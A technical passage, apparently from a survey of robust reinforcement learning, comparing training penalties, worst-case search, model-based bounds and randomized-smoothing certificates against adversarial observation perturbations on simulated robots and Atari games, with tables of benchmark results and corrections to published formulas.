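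A DDPG agent adds a difficulty because it acts without randomness. Any change to its action, however small, gives a total variation distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore analysed a smoothed version of the policy, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each component of the action. If an attack moves the action by a distance $d$, they give the total variation distance as approximately $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;d/\sigma$. That is twice the correct value, because the proof leaves out the factor of ½ in the definition. For $d = \sigma/10$ the formula gives 0.080, and the true distance is 0.040. The penalty is

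$$\mathcal{R}_{DDPG} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \|\pi(\hat s) - \pi(s)\|_2$$

The extra factor of 2 is harmless here because a weight chosen by experiment multiplies the whole penalty. Unlike SA-PPO, SA-DDPG does not square the movement. Halving a movement halves the SA-DDPG penalty but cuts the SA-PPO penalty to a quarter, so SA-PPO does relatively little to shrink movements that are already small.

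Neither penalty depends on whether the new action is worse than the old one. A given shift in torque incurs the same penalty whether a robot arm is waiting for an object or about to grasp it.

### RADIAL-PPO and the worst-case action probability

Oikarinen and colleagues took the consequences of actions into account. Their method for Q-networks compares the bounds on different actions, which is impossible when there are infinitely many actions. RADIAL-PPO instead computes the PPO loss using the least favourable probability for each recorded action.

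An attacker wants the reverse of what PPO aims for, so actions that turned out better than expected (positive advantage $A_t$) should become less probable and the others more probable. The worst-case probability of the recorded action $a_t$ is therefore

$$\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} \text{its lower limit over the ball} & \text{if } A_t \geq 0 \\ \text{its upper limit over the ball} & \text{if } A_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

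The loss is PPO's usual one with $\hat\pi$ in place of the current policy:

$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\min\left(\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{old}}A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{old}},\, 1-\eta,\, 1+\eta\Big)A_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{old}$ is the policy that collected the experience, and the clip function restricts the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

For a Gaussian policy, an action's probability density is lowest when the mean is as far from the action as the box allows, and highest when the mean is as close as possible. Suppose the agent in the torque example drew the action 0.60, and the current and old policies are the same. With the mean at 0.35, the action is half a standard deviation away. The farthest mean in the interval box is 0.17, which multiplies the density by 0.78. The nearest is 0.53, which multiplies it by 1.12. If the action had an advantage of 2, the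 quantity that PPO maximizes falls from 2 to 1.57 at the farthest mean. If the advantage was −2, it falls from −2 to −2.24 at the nearest mean. When the advantage is near zero, the quantity stays near zero wherever the mean lies in the box.

A second 2026 paper, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, rebuilt the main methods in a new software library. It reports that RADIAL's public code uses a different formula from the published one. The code takes the minimum of PPO's expression over the lower, upper and unperturbed ratios. But the two formulas always give the same value. When the advantage is positive, PPO's expression never falls as the ratio rises, so the minimum is at the lower limit. When the advantage is negative, the expression never rises with the ratio, so the minimum is at the upper limit.

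### Relaxations compared with sampled attacks

Zhang and colleagues estimated the maximum in their penalties in two ways. Linear relaxation gives an upper limit, so lowering it guarantees a limit on the true maximum. Sampled attacks search for a bad observation and give a lower limit. An ordinary gradient search gets stuck at its starting point, the true observation, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. They therefore used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step.

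The table shows the agents' average episode rewards on simulated robots under the strongest of five attacks, with $\varepsilon$ measured on normalized inputs.

| Method and task | No penalty | Penalty from sampled attacks | Penalty from relaxations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 733 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 914 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 884 | 6,074 | 4,690 |
| DDPG, Ant | 142 | 2,007 | 1,820 |
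| DDPG, Hopper | 606 | 1,609 | 1,202 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 92 | 423 | 1,000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −27.9 | −12.1 | −12.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 790 | 1,210 | 1,986 |

Either form of the penalty helped in every task. Training on attacked observations without a penalty often made agents much worse. In Hopper, a PPO agent trained with attacks on half of the steps earned a reward of 174 when it was not under attack, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent. In Humanoid, which has 376 inputs, the penalty raised the reward without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624 when computed with sampled attacks and to 6,401 when computed with relaxations. The gain over ordinary PPO held across at least 15 training runs.

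Relaxations did not beat sampled attacks overall. They scored lower in all three PPO tasks. With DDPG, they scored much higher in Inverted Pendulum and Walker2d, lower in Ant and Hopper, and about the same in Reacher. Each DDPG figure comes from the median agent of 11 training runs, so these results are less likely to depend on one lucky agent. A plausible reason for the lower scores is that part of the relaxation penalty comes from slack in the bounds, and reducing that part restricts the policy without making it safer.

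An error in the original code, found by Andam and colleagues, also affects the comparison. It makes the random noise nearly vanish while $\varepsilon$ is small. Since $\varepsilon$ starts at zero and rises during training, the search would have had trouble leaving its starting point early on. The sampled penalty did better in most of these comparisons despite using this faulty search. A working search might improve its results further, or might restrict the policy more and make them worse.

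Andam and colleagues tracked the upper limit and the noisy search's estimate during training with relaxations, and found a large gap between them. Another search method found worse observations in a single step, so part of the gap came from the weakness of the noisy search rather than from loose bounds.

### Tuning the penalty as a constraint

All of these methods need a weight for the penalty, which researchers usually choose by trying several values and then keep fixed. In their paper on constrained training, Andam and colleagues adjust it automatically. They first derive another limit on the lost return, which contains both earlier ideas:

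$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{wc}) \leq -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\, a \sim \pi^{wc}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma \max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}\big]$$

The first term is the performance lost to the attacked actions in states that the agent would visit even without the attack. It is the same as the RADIAL loss, apart from PPO's clipping. The second term accounts for the attack leading the agent into other states, and it has the same form as the SA-PPO penalty. This is a reason to combine the two methods, but it does not prove that the combination works better, because the actual drop in performance may be far below the bound that training reduces.

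The constrained version then sets a tolerance, such as a loss of 20 percent of the current return, and asks for the best policy that stays within it. If $C$ is the computed limit on the loss and $\Delta$ is the tolerated loss, the weight $\lambda$ changes after each round of experience:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \Delta)\big)$$

The weight rises while the limit exceeds the tolerance and falls once the limit is below it, and $\nu$ sets how fast it changes. Andam and colleagues call the method RaC ("robustness as a constraint"). RaC-SA uses the total variation inequality for $C$, and RaC-Radial uses the two-term limit.

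Taken literally, the constraint is extremely strict. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the highest possible return of $100\,R_{max}$, a 20 percent tolerance allows a loss of $20\,R_{max}$, which limits the average total variation distance to 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean could typically move by only about 0.2 percent of a standard deviation. To relax the method, Andam and colleagues estimate the largest reward from recent experience, omit the terms for the change between successive policies, cap $\lambda$ at a value between 0.05 and 1, and rescale the penalty's gradient to match that of the return. If the constraint is rarely satisfied, $\lambda$ may rise to its cap and stay there, which would make it a fixed weight again.

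The tolerance did not predict how much reward agents lost in tests. With a 20 percent tolerance, the RaC-SA agent in Hopper lost 53 percent of its reward under the strongest attack, while the one in HalfCheetah, with a 50 percent tolerance, lost less than 4 percent. A stricter tolerance was not reliably safer. Under one type of attack, RaC-Radial in HalfCheetah scored 888 with a 10 percent tolerance and 4,680 with a 20 percent tolerance.

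### Reusing the bounds for importance sampling

SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO treat each step separately, but small losses can build up over an episode. WocaR addresses this with an additional critic network that estimates returns under attack. Advis, the method in the importance-sampling paper, tries to address it without an additional network.

Importance sampling estimates how one policy would perform from episodes that another policy collected, by giving more weight to the episodes that the first policy would have been more likely to produce. Advis multiplies together the RADIAL ratios for every step of an episode:

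$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The average of $\rho$ times the return estimates the return under attack. Training can raise this estimate directly or reduce its distance from the ordinary return. Advis needs no additional experience because it reuses the episodes the agent collected for PPO.

Products of many ratios are unstable. A ratio of 0.78 at each step gives a weight of about 0.08 after ten steps and less than one ten-billionth after a hundred. Advis therefore works on short stretches of an episode, raises $\varepsilon$ gradually, and uses lower-variance versions of importance sampling, some of which divide by the total weight.

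Andam and colleagues describe the estimators as unbiased, or at least as converging to the right answer with enough data. That is true when the target is a real policy, but the worst-case probabilities do not form one. In the torque example, suppose the actions 0.60 and 0.10 both have positive advantages. The density of 0.60 is lowest when the mean is 0.17, and that of 0.10 when the mean is 0.53. No single altered observation can produce both means, and the resulting densities need not add up to 1. The estimate is a reasonable training signal, but it is not the return under any particular attack or a proven lower limit.

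Advis trains fairly quickly. With similar batch sizes, it took 1.7 hours to train in HalfCheetah, compared with 2.2 hours for the SA penalty, 2.4 for RADIAL and 1.2 for ordinary PPO.

### Testing each agent against 2,328 learned attackers

Both 2026 papers use the same tests, with three attacks that must be trained against each agent. Robust Sarsa, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, uses a newly learned value function. SA-RL, from their 2021 paper, trains a second agent to choose the false observations. PA-AD trains a second agent to choose a harmful action, then uses a gradient step to find an observation that pushes the victim towards that action.

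These attackers' performance depends on settings such as their learning rates. Andam and colleagues tried 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, which makes 2,328 attackers per agent: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust Sarsa. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200. Testing one agent on one task took about 1,382 processor-hours.

The most damaging 5 percent of PA-AD settings overlapped little across six training methods. An attacker tuned against one agent can therefore make another look robust, which is a good reason to test many settings. Averages over attackers can also mislead. In one comparison of five agents, an agent with catastrophic failures ranked first by both mean and median.

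The table shows rewards without an attack and under the most damaging attacker. "SA" is the SA-PPO penalty with a fixed weight.

| Method | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
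| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 2,877 | 1,054 | 4,588 | 3,977 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 2,276 | 1,074 | 5,763 | 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 3,728 | 2,617 | 1,487 | 5,585 | 4,644 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

The evidence most consistently supports combining penalties. Adding the SA penalty raised the worst scores of both RADIAL and WocaR on all three tasks. In Walker2d, WocaR's worst score rose from 185 to 4,444.

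Adjusting the weight automatically usually helped too, but RaC-SA did slightly worse than the fixed SA penalty in Hopper, and RaC-Radial did worse than plain RADIAL in HalfCheetah. In Hopper, the agents with the best worst-case scores earned about a quarter less reward than the SA agent when there was no attack.

The Advis paper reports that Advis has the best worst-case score on every task, but it compares Advis only with single methods. When compared with the combinations of methods in the other paper, Advis has the best score only in Hopper.

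Differences between individual rows are weak evidence. Each row shows one agent per task, chosen because it did best under attack in Andam and colleagues' search over training settings. Another training run with the same settings might do worse. Each score is also an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the episodes, so it leaves out the worst quarter.

None of these scores is a certificate, and the total variation inequality cannot turn them into one. The agents in the tests always took the mean action, without random noise. For such a policy, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, at any observation where the attacker can change the action at all.

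A smaller test could miss the SA agent's weakness in Walker2d. The agent did worse on average than Advis under the worst 2 percent of attackers but better over larger groups of the worst attackers, so its score of 401 comes from a small minority of the 2,328 attackers. A random sample of 30 attackers would have a 55 percent chance of including none from the worst 2 percent.

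## From unchanged actions to a guaranteed return

An action-stability certificate covers one decision, while a return sums the rewards from hundreds or thousands of steps. Certificates for individual steps can together form a proof about the return, but only if every step has one.

### When every step has a certificate

Suppose a deep Q-network plays an episode without an attack, passing through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, and a verifier certifies its action at each state for a radius $\varepsilon$. Now take the same episode with an attacker who can change each coordinate of every observation by at most $\varepsilon$ but cannot alter anything else. The starting state and the environment's random draws are the same. The agent chooses each action deterministically from its current input alone.

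Under these premises the attacked episode is identical to the clean one. The proof is by induction. Both episodes start in $s_0$. If both are in $s_t$ at step $t$, the altered observation lies in the ball around the true one, so the certificate guarantees the same action $a_t$. The next state depends only on the state, the action and a random draw $w_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$$

All three are the same in both episodes, so both collect the same reward and move to the same $s_{t+1}$, where the argument repeats.

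The attacked return therefore equals the clean return exactly, whereas the total-variation inequality only bounds the difference between them. The proof requires neither knowledge of $f$ nor accurate Q-values from the network. In the 50 Pong episodes in which Zhang and colleagues certified every action, no attack at $1/255$ could have lowered the agent's score.

If an agent's input is the last four screens, an altered screen stays in that input for three more steps. The proof still works because the ball around the input covers changes to all four screens. The proof fails for an agent that carries an internal memory from step to step, unless the certificate also covers changes to that memory.

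### What one missing certificate costs

Suppose the verifier fails at step $k$ and succeeds at every other step. The two episodes are identical up to step $k$, where the attacker may be able to make the agent take a different action. That action can lead to a state that was not in the clean episode. The induction cannot continue, because it needs both episodes to be in the same state and this is no longer guaranteed. The certificates for $s_{k+1}, s_{k+2}, \dots$ are still valid, but they concern observations that the agent may never receive.

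For example, a robot earns 1 point for each step it stays in a corridor, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The verifier certifies every action except the one at step 91, where an attacker can send the robot into a side room with no rewards and no way out. The attack reduces the return from 1,000 to 90, although 99.9 percent of the actions had certificates.

If rewards are never negative and nothing else is known about the environment, the guaranteed return is the reward collected before the first uncertified step. A certification rate of 99 percent leaves about ten uncertified steps in an episode of 1,000. If they fall at random, the first comes at about step 91 on average, so the proof covers only about 9 percent of the episode. If each step independently had a 1 percent chance of lacking a certificate, only about one episode in 23,000 would be fully certified. With a 0.1 percent chance,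 about 37 percent of episodes would be. In real games, uncertified steps probably cluster because successive screens are so alike, which would make fully certified episodes more common than these figures suggest.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. An agent can take either route safely if nobody attacks it. On the route near the bomb, even a very small change in the agent's action can be disastrous, so limiting how much each action can change may not be enough to keep the agent safe.

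### Searching every action the bounds allow

Even where the stability check fails, the bounds may rule out some actions. With $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ for the lower and upper limits over the ball, an attacker can bring about action $a$ only if it belongs to the set

$$\Gamma(s) = \{a : \overline Q(s,a) \geq \max_b \underline Q(s,b)\}$$

Oikarinen and colleagues use this set to search for the worst possible episode. From the starting state, the search tries every action in $\Gamma$, then every possible action in each resulting state, and so on until the episode ends. The lowest total reward on any branch is the absolute worst-case reward. Unlike the certificates from a clean episode, this search computes the bounds in the states that an attack could lead to.

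If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, the real attacked episode must be one of the branches, so its return cannot be lower than the lowest return among them. In a random environment, each branch shows only one of the possible outcomes of its actions. The search also needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, and its result applies to only one starting state.

The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. Two possible actions at each step give 1,024 sequences over 10 steps and about $10^{24}$ over 80. Loose bounds make this worse by adding branches that no attacker could cause. In the three-action network at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the separate intervals are 2.3 to 4.7 for A, 1.2 to 2.8 for B and 0.35 to 3.15 for C, so all three actions are in $\Gamma$, even though linear bounds on the differences prove that the agent always takes A.

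### The greedy shortcut

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore propose the greedy worst-case reward, which takes less computation. At each step they follow only the action in $\Gamma$ with the lowest Q-value, so a single episode is enough.

They compared the greedy measure with the full search on a task small enough for both, which was to determine whether a RADIAL-DQN agent in Freeway completes its first crossing within 80 steps. The two measures agreed in every episode at radii of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 brightness steps. At radii of 1.3 and 1.4, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure was too high in the other three.

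The greedy measure can overestimate the worst-case return, so it can't be used as a guarantee. This happens because a Q-value estimates the return if nobody interferes later. Suppose an attacker can make an agent go left or right. Going left has a Q-value of 5 and leads to a place where every later action is certified. Going right has a Q-value of 8 and leads to a cliff edge, where a second attack reduces the return to 0. The greedy measure is 5 because it uses the action with the lower Q-value, but the worst case is 0.

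The measure can also be too low, because $\Gamma$ may contain actions that no attacker can cause. So it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it can still show when a certification rate is misleading. All figures in the table are for $\varepsilon = 1/255$.

| Agent and game | Actions certified | Score under PGD | Greedy worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, Pong | 89.4% | 21 | 21 |
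| SA-DQN, Bank Heist | 97.6% | 1,237 | 1,197 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Road Runner | 99.4% | 44,445 | 45,770 |
| SA-DQN, Road Runner | 60.2% | 44,300 | 0 |

In Pong, about one action in ten lacked a certificate, yet the agent lost no points when it took the lowest-valued possible action each time. In Road Runner, the same rule reduced SA-DQN's score to zero, though an actual attack might not be able to do so. The agent scored 44,300 under PGD, but PGD only tries to change the action, not to find a bad one, so another attack might produce a lower score. The agent's worst-case score could be anywhere from 0 to 44,300.

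Loose bounds can produce very low scores. For example, an undefended A3C agent in Pong kept its score of 21 under PGD but had a greedy worst-case reward of −21.

### WocaR's worst-case critic

The search starts again from each new starting state. WocaR, the method of Liang and colleagues, instead trains a network to estimate the worst-case return from any state. This additional critic learns from a modified Bellman equation:

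$$\underline Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} \underline Q^\pi(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\underline Q^\pi$ is the value under the worst attack, and $A_{adv}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker can make the policy take in the next state. In the three-state environment described earlier, an attacker can make the ordinary best policy take either action in any state. The equation then gives a value of 0 to staying in $S_1$ and 1 to leaving it, because the attacker prevents any reward after the first point.

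Repeatedly applying this equation to every state and action converges to the exact worst-case values. If sound bounds give a set that contains $A_{adv}$ but may also include impossible actions, the result is a lower bound on those values. For a small environment with known transition probabilities, that would be a real certificate.

WocaR cannot apply the equation in every state, so it trains a neural network, the critic, to satisfy it on recorded steps. Nothing limits the critic's error in states missing from the recordings, and attacks often lead to those states. Errors also build up. If the critic is 0.1 too optimistic at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, its estimate is too high by 10. With continuous actions, the estimate can also be too high because the program searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent and may not find it.

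Liang and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with rewards under a strong learned attack during training on two simulated robots. The estimates followed the same trend but were on a different scale, because training normalizes rewards. The critic is therefore a useful training signal, but its estimates don't provide a guaranteed score.

The policy learns to choose actions that the critic values highly. A separate penalty discourages changes in the policy's output, with more weight on states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. In Pong, those are states where the ball is near the paddle. Against PA-AD, the learned attack described in the previous section, the DQN version of WocaR scored 754 in Bank Heist at $\varepsilon = 3/255$, compared with 508 for RADIAL-DQN and 489 for SA-DQN. This version took 18 hours to train, about as long as RADIAL-DQN. But in Andam and colleagues'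 larger test, WocaR on its own did very badly in Walker2d.

### Bounding the whole loop when the dynamics are known

If the function $f$ is available as a formula, a verifier can pass sets of states through the policy and the environment in turn, which is called closed-loop verification. This repairs the induction by replacing the single state $s_t$ with a set that contains every state an attacker could have brought about by step $t$. The agent's actions may then change, as long as the verifier tracks the states that result.

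Suppose a cart's position is $s$, its next position is $s + a$, and its policy is to move halfway back to the centre, so $a = -0.5\,\hat s$. The observation $\hat s$ can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With $d$ for the error in the observation, the next position is

$$s' = s - 0.5(s + d) = 0.5s - 0.5d$$

If $s$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then so does $s'$, and by induction so do all later positions. Let the reward per step be $1 - |s|$, which then never falls below 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return over an unlimited number of steps is at least $0.9/0.01 = 90$, even if the attacker changes the action at every step. When the cart starts at 0.1, the attacker can force this minimum by always reporting a position of zero, so that the cart never moves.

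A verifier that uses separate intervals for the state and the action cannot prove this. It bounds $s$ and $a$ each between −0.1 and 0.1, then adds them to get a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The real action moves the cart back towards the centre, but separate intervals do not capture how $a$ depends on $s$. The resulting slack is tolerable in a single pass through a network, but here it compounds with every step. The half-width grows from $r$ to $1.5r + 0.05$ at each step, reaching 11.4 after 10 steps and about 665 after 20.

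Verifiers that express the action as a linear function of the state avoid much of this loss. Branch-and-bound also helps, as in the control application of α,β-CROWN mentioned earlier. But these methods need equations for the environment that they can pass bounds through. An Atari game is a program with known rules, but a verifier would have to bound the program's branches and screen rendering as well as the network.

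### CAROL: bounds through a learned model

In most reinforcement-learning tasks, $f$ is unknown. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduced CAROL, a method for continuous actions. CAROL learns a network $E$ that predicts the next state and the reward, then treats $E$ as the environment.

The verifier starts from a sampled state and widens it by $\varepsilon$ to get a box of possible observations. The policy network turns this into a box of actions, and the model turns the boxes of states and actions into a box of next states and a range of rewards. The verifier widens these by a margin $\varepsilon_E$ to allow for the model's error, and repeats the process for $T$ steps. Adding up the lowest reward from each step gives a worst-case total for that start. The verifier draws any random noise in the policy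 or the environment once and holds it fixed while computing bounds that cover all possible attacks. Averaging the worst-case totals over $N$ runs gives the estimate $\hat R^\#$.

A small example with known dynamics shows the calculation. The state starts at 1, the policy sets the action equal to the observation, and both the next state and the reward are $s + a$, ignoring zero-mean noise. Without an attack, two steps earn $2 + 4 = 6$. If an attacker can change each observation by up to 0.5, the first action is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the second state are between 1.5 and 2.5. The second action is then between 1 and 3, the second reward is between 2.5 and 5.5, and the total is between 4 and 8. The lower limit is exact because an attacker who always subtracts 0.5 reduces the return to 4.

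For a learned model, Yang and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected return $R$ under the worst attack satisfies

$$R \;\geq\; \hat R^\# - \frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}[R^\#]}{N}} - \big(1 - (1-\delta_E)^T\big)\,C$$

The second term accounts for sampling. With 25 starting states and 95 percent confidence, it subtracts 0.89 standard deviations of the worst-case total. The third term accounts for model error. In each state, the model's prediction is within $\varepsilon_E$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta_E$, and Yang and colleagues set this probability to 0.9. The chance that every prediction stays within the margin could be as low as 35 percent over 10 steps, 12 percent over 20, and practically zero over a full episode of 1,000, so the theorem subtracts the whole of $C$.

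The constant $C$ depends on the largest possible model error and on how steeply the reward, model and policy respond to their inputs. The published formula makes $C$ too small. It assumes that an error in the state grows by a factor of $L_E L_\pi$ per step, where $L_E$ is the steepness of the model and $L_\pi$ is that of the policy. This factor covers the error's effect through the action but omits its direct effect on the next state. For example, if the policy always outputs the same action, then $L_\pi = 0$ and the formula implies that an old error vanishes at the next step, but a robot that is a centimetre off course remains off course. A factor of $L_E(1+L_\pi)$ would cover both effects.

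The theorem also requires the error margin to hold for every state and action, but Yang and colleagues measured it on held-out data. An attack may take the agent to states unlike any in those data. Their charts of certified performance show $\hat R^\#$ divided by the number of steps $T$, without the two terms that the theorem subtracts.

During training, CAROL penalizes the gap between the ordinary and worst-case totals and adjusts the penalty's weight automatically. Training uses plain intervals over a one-step horizon, while the final evaluation uses CROWN. In Yang and colleagues' tests at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, CAROL's certified rewards were better than those of ordinary training, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO. But in episodes of 1,000 steps, they were no longer good at a horizon of 10 steps for Ant, a four-legged robot, and 20 for HalfCheetah. Assuming a perfect model raised the certified values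 and gave Walker2d reasonable ones over longer horizons, but the general trend hardly changed, so slack in the bounds probably causes much of the failure.

The next table shows average measured rewards. The attack searches for the observation that changes the action most within a given radius. That radius is 0.05 for Ant and Walker2d and 0.075 for the others, which is 13 to 19 times the radius of the certificates. MBPO is the ordinary model-based method that CAROL builds on.

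| Task | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attacked | MBPO, attacked | SA-PPO, attacked | RADIAL-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,290 | 3,201 | 2,874 | 3,214 | 3,100 |
| Ant | 5,697 | 5,362 | 406 | 5,327 | 4,479 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,822 | 3,962 | 2,315 | 3,232 | 3,410 |
| Walker2d | 3,784 | 3,774 | 3,617 | 4,444 | 3,023 |

CAROL does about as well as the other robust methods on these tasks. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the ordinary PPO walker described earlier also withstood this kind of attack but failed under a stronger one.

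### Adding noise to the observations

In randomised smoothing, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before choosing an action. The noise partly masks an attacker's small change, and the larger $\sigma$ is, the less the change can affect the distribution of episodes. The method needs neither bounds on the network nor a model of the environment.

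Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the attacker by a single budget $B$ for the whole episode. If $\delta_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$, the budget requires

$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|_2^2 + \|\delta_2\|_2^2 + \dots} \;\leq\; B$$

where $\|\delta_t\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. Suppose the noisy agent reaches a certain return with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks it. Their theorem guarantees that under any attack within the budget it still does so with probability at least

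$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. If $p = 0.9$ and the budget equals $\sigma$, the guaranteed probability is $\Phi(1.28 - 1) \approx 0.61$. If the budget is twice $\sigma$, it is 0.24.

The same formula was already known for image classifiers, where an attack shifts the cloud of noisy inputs. In an episode, the attacker can watch how the noise affects the agent's early actions and choose later changes accordingly, so the attacked observations are no longer a shifted cloud. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting gives the attacker no advantage. No attacker can lower the probability by more than the formula gives for one who spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation.

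Applying the formula at every possible level of return gives a lower bound on the average return. Suppose an agent scores at least 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.5, so its average is 1.4. With $B/\sigma = 0.5$, the guaranteed probabilities are 0.78 and 0.31, and the guaranteed average is 1.09. In practice, the probabilities are estimates from unattacked play. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and a confidence level of 95 percent.

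The experiments used cart-pole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically about 100 steps. In both, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average return was higher than an ordinary agent's average return under a practical attack. For full games of Pong, the guarantee was vacuous because the theorem allows for environments in which one early change ruins everything that follows, whereas losing a point in Pong has little effect on the next. To win many points, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of points. The noise would have to grow in proportion, and the agent cannot play with that much noise.

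The budget is also hard to compare with a perturbation ball. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of one 84 by 84 screen by $1/255$ requires a budget of $84/255 \approx 0.33$. Doing so for 1,000 screens requires 10.4, and keeping $B/\sigma$ at 1 would then require $\sigma$ to be about ten times the brightness range. But a budget of 0.4 also covers changing a single pixel by 102 brightness steps, which is outside a ball that limits each pixel's change to $1/255$.

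Smoothing works for networks of any size, but its certificate applies only to the agent that runs with the added noise, and it holds with a stated confidence, not certainty. Computing the certificate also requires thousands of episodes without an attacker, whose starting states come from the same distribution that the agent will face in use.

### Other bounds from smoothing

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both actions and returns. For actions, it averages the Q-values over noisy copies of an observation. The average cannot change quickly as the observation changes, so the best action's lead over the second-best gives a radius within which the chosen action is guaranteed to stay the same. For returns, one version smooths whole episodes, and another searches through the action changes that are possible under attack, much like the absolute worst-case search.

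*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, by Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, states that CROP covers only attackers who do not adapt to what has already happened. The paper's method, ReCePS, limits how far an attack can move the distribution of episodes, as measured by a divergence. It then solves a convex optimization problem to find the lowest average return that any distribution within that limit could have. The program uses 1,000 episodes to solve this problem and another 10,000 to compute a bound with 99 percent confidence. The method also handles other attack budgets, including a limit on the number of actions an attacker can replace directly.

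Mu and colleagues report tighter bounds than Kumar and colleagues in cart-pole and Freeway. The improvement can come from better statistics, but not from a better account of the attacker. If the return depends only on the first noisy coordinate and falls as that coordinate rises, an attacker can lower the probability of reaching each level of return to exactly the value in Kumar and colleagues' formula, so no valid method that uses only the distribution of unattacked returns can guarantee more. Mu and colleagues' proof compares their method with a version that checks a limited number of return levels. Their Freeway tests go up to a budget of 0.4 with noise of 0.05, so $B/\sigma = 8$. At that ratio, even a return that the agent reaches 99.9 percent of the time has a guaranteed probability below one in a million.

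### Certificates for risk-averse users

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to a measure that gives bad episodes more weight, the exponential utility of the return $X$:

$$U_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

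For $\beta$ close to zero, this is roughly the average plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. If an agent always earns 10, its utility is 10. If it earns 0 or 20 with equal probability, its average is also 10, but with $\beta = -0.2$ its utility is about 3.4. The certificate is a lower limit on this utility under attack, again with 99 percent confidence.

The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, which on its own would exclude most attacks. Kumar and colleagues' lemma shows that spreading a budget over an episode gives an attacker no advantage, which appears to extend the derivation to those attacks for the two kinds of budget in the experiments.

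The guarantee depends on the choice of divergence. For a budget equal to $\sigma$, Li, Panda and Xiang prove that the total variation distance is at most $2\Phi(0.5) - 1 \approx 0.38$. An agent that wins with probability 0.9 is then guaranteed to win with probability at least 0.52, while Kumar and colleagues' formula guarantees 0.61. The divergence that Li, Panda and Xiang use for budgets based on squared changes can avoid this gap.

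They trained agents with different values of $\beta$ for cart-pole, a simulated lunar lander and a machine-replacement problem. Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher certified limits than ordinary training, even when the certificate was for the plain average. In the lunar-lander task, the limits rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

The machine-replacement problem suggests a reason. Maintenance costs 2, while repairing a worn-out machine costs 5. The best policy is to maintain the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. The agent is then more likely to make the same decision when the observed wear is slightly wrong. If the threshold is too low, the agent maintains the machine so often that the added cost reduces its guaranteed return.

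## Where certificates become vacuous

A certificate can be useless because the bounds are too wide to prove anything, even if no small change could mislead the agent. It can also be useless when the proof succeeds, if the real disturbance lies outside the perturbation ball. Enlarging the ball covers more disturbances but also widens the bounds.

### How intervals widen with depth, width and radius

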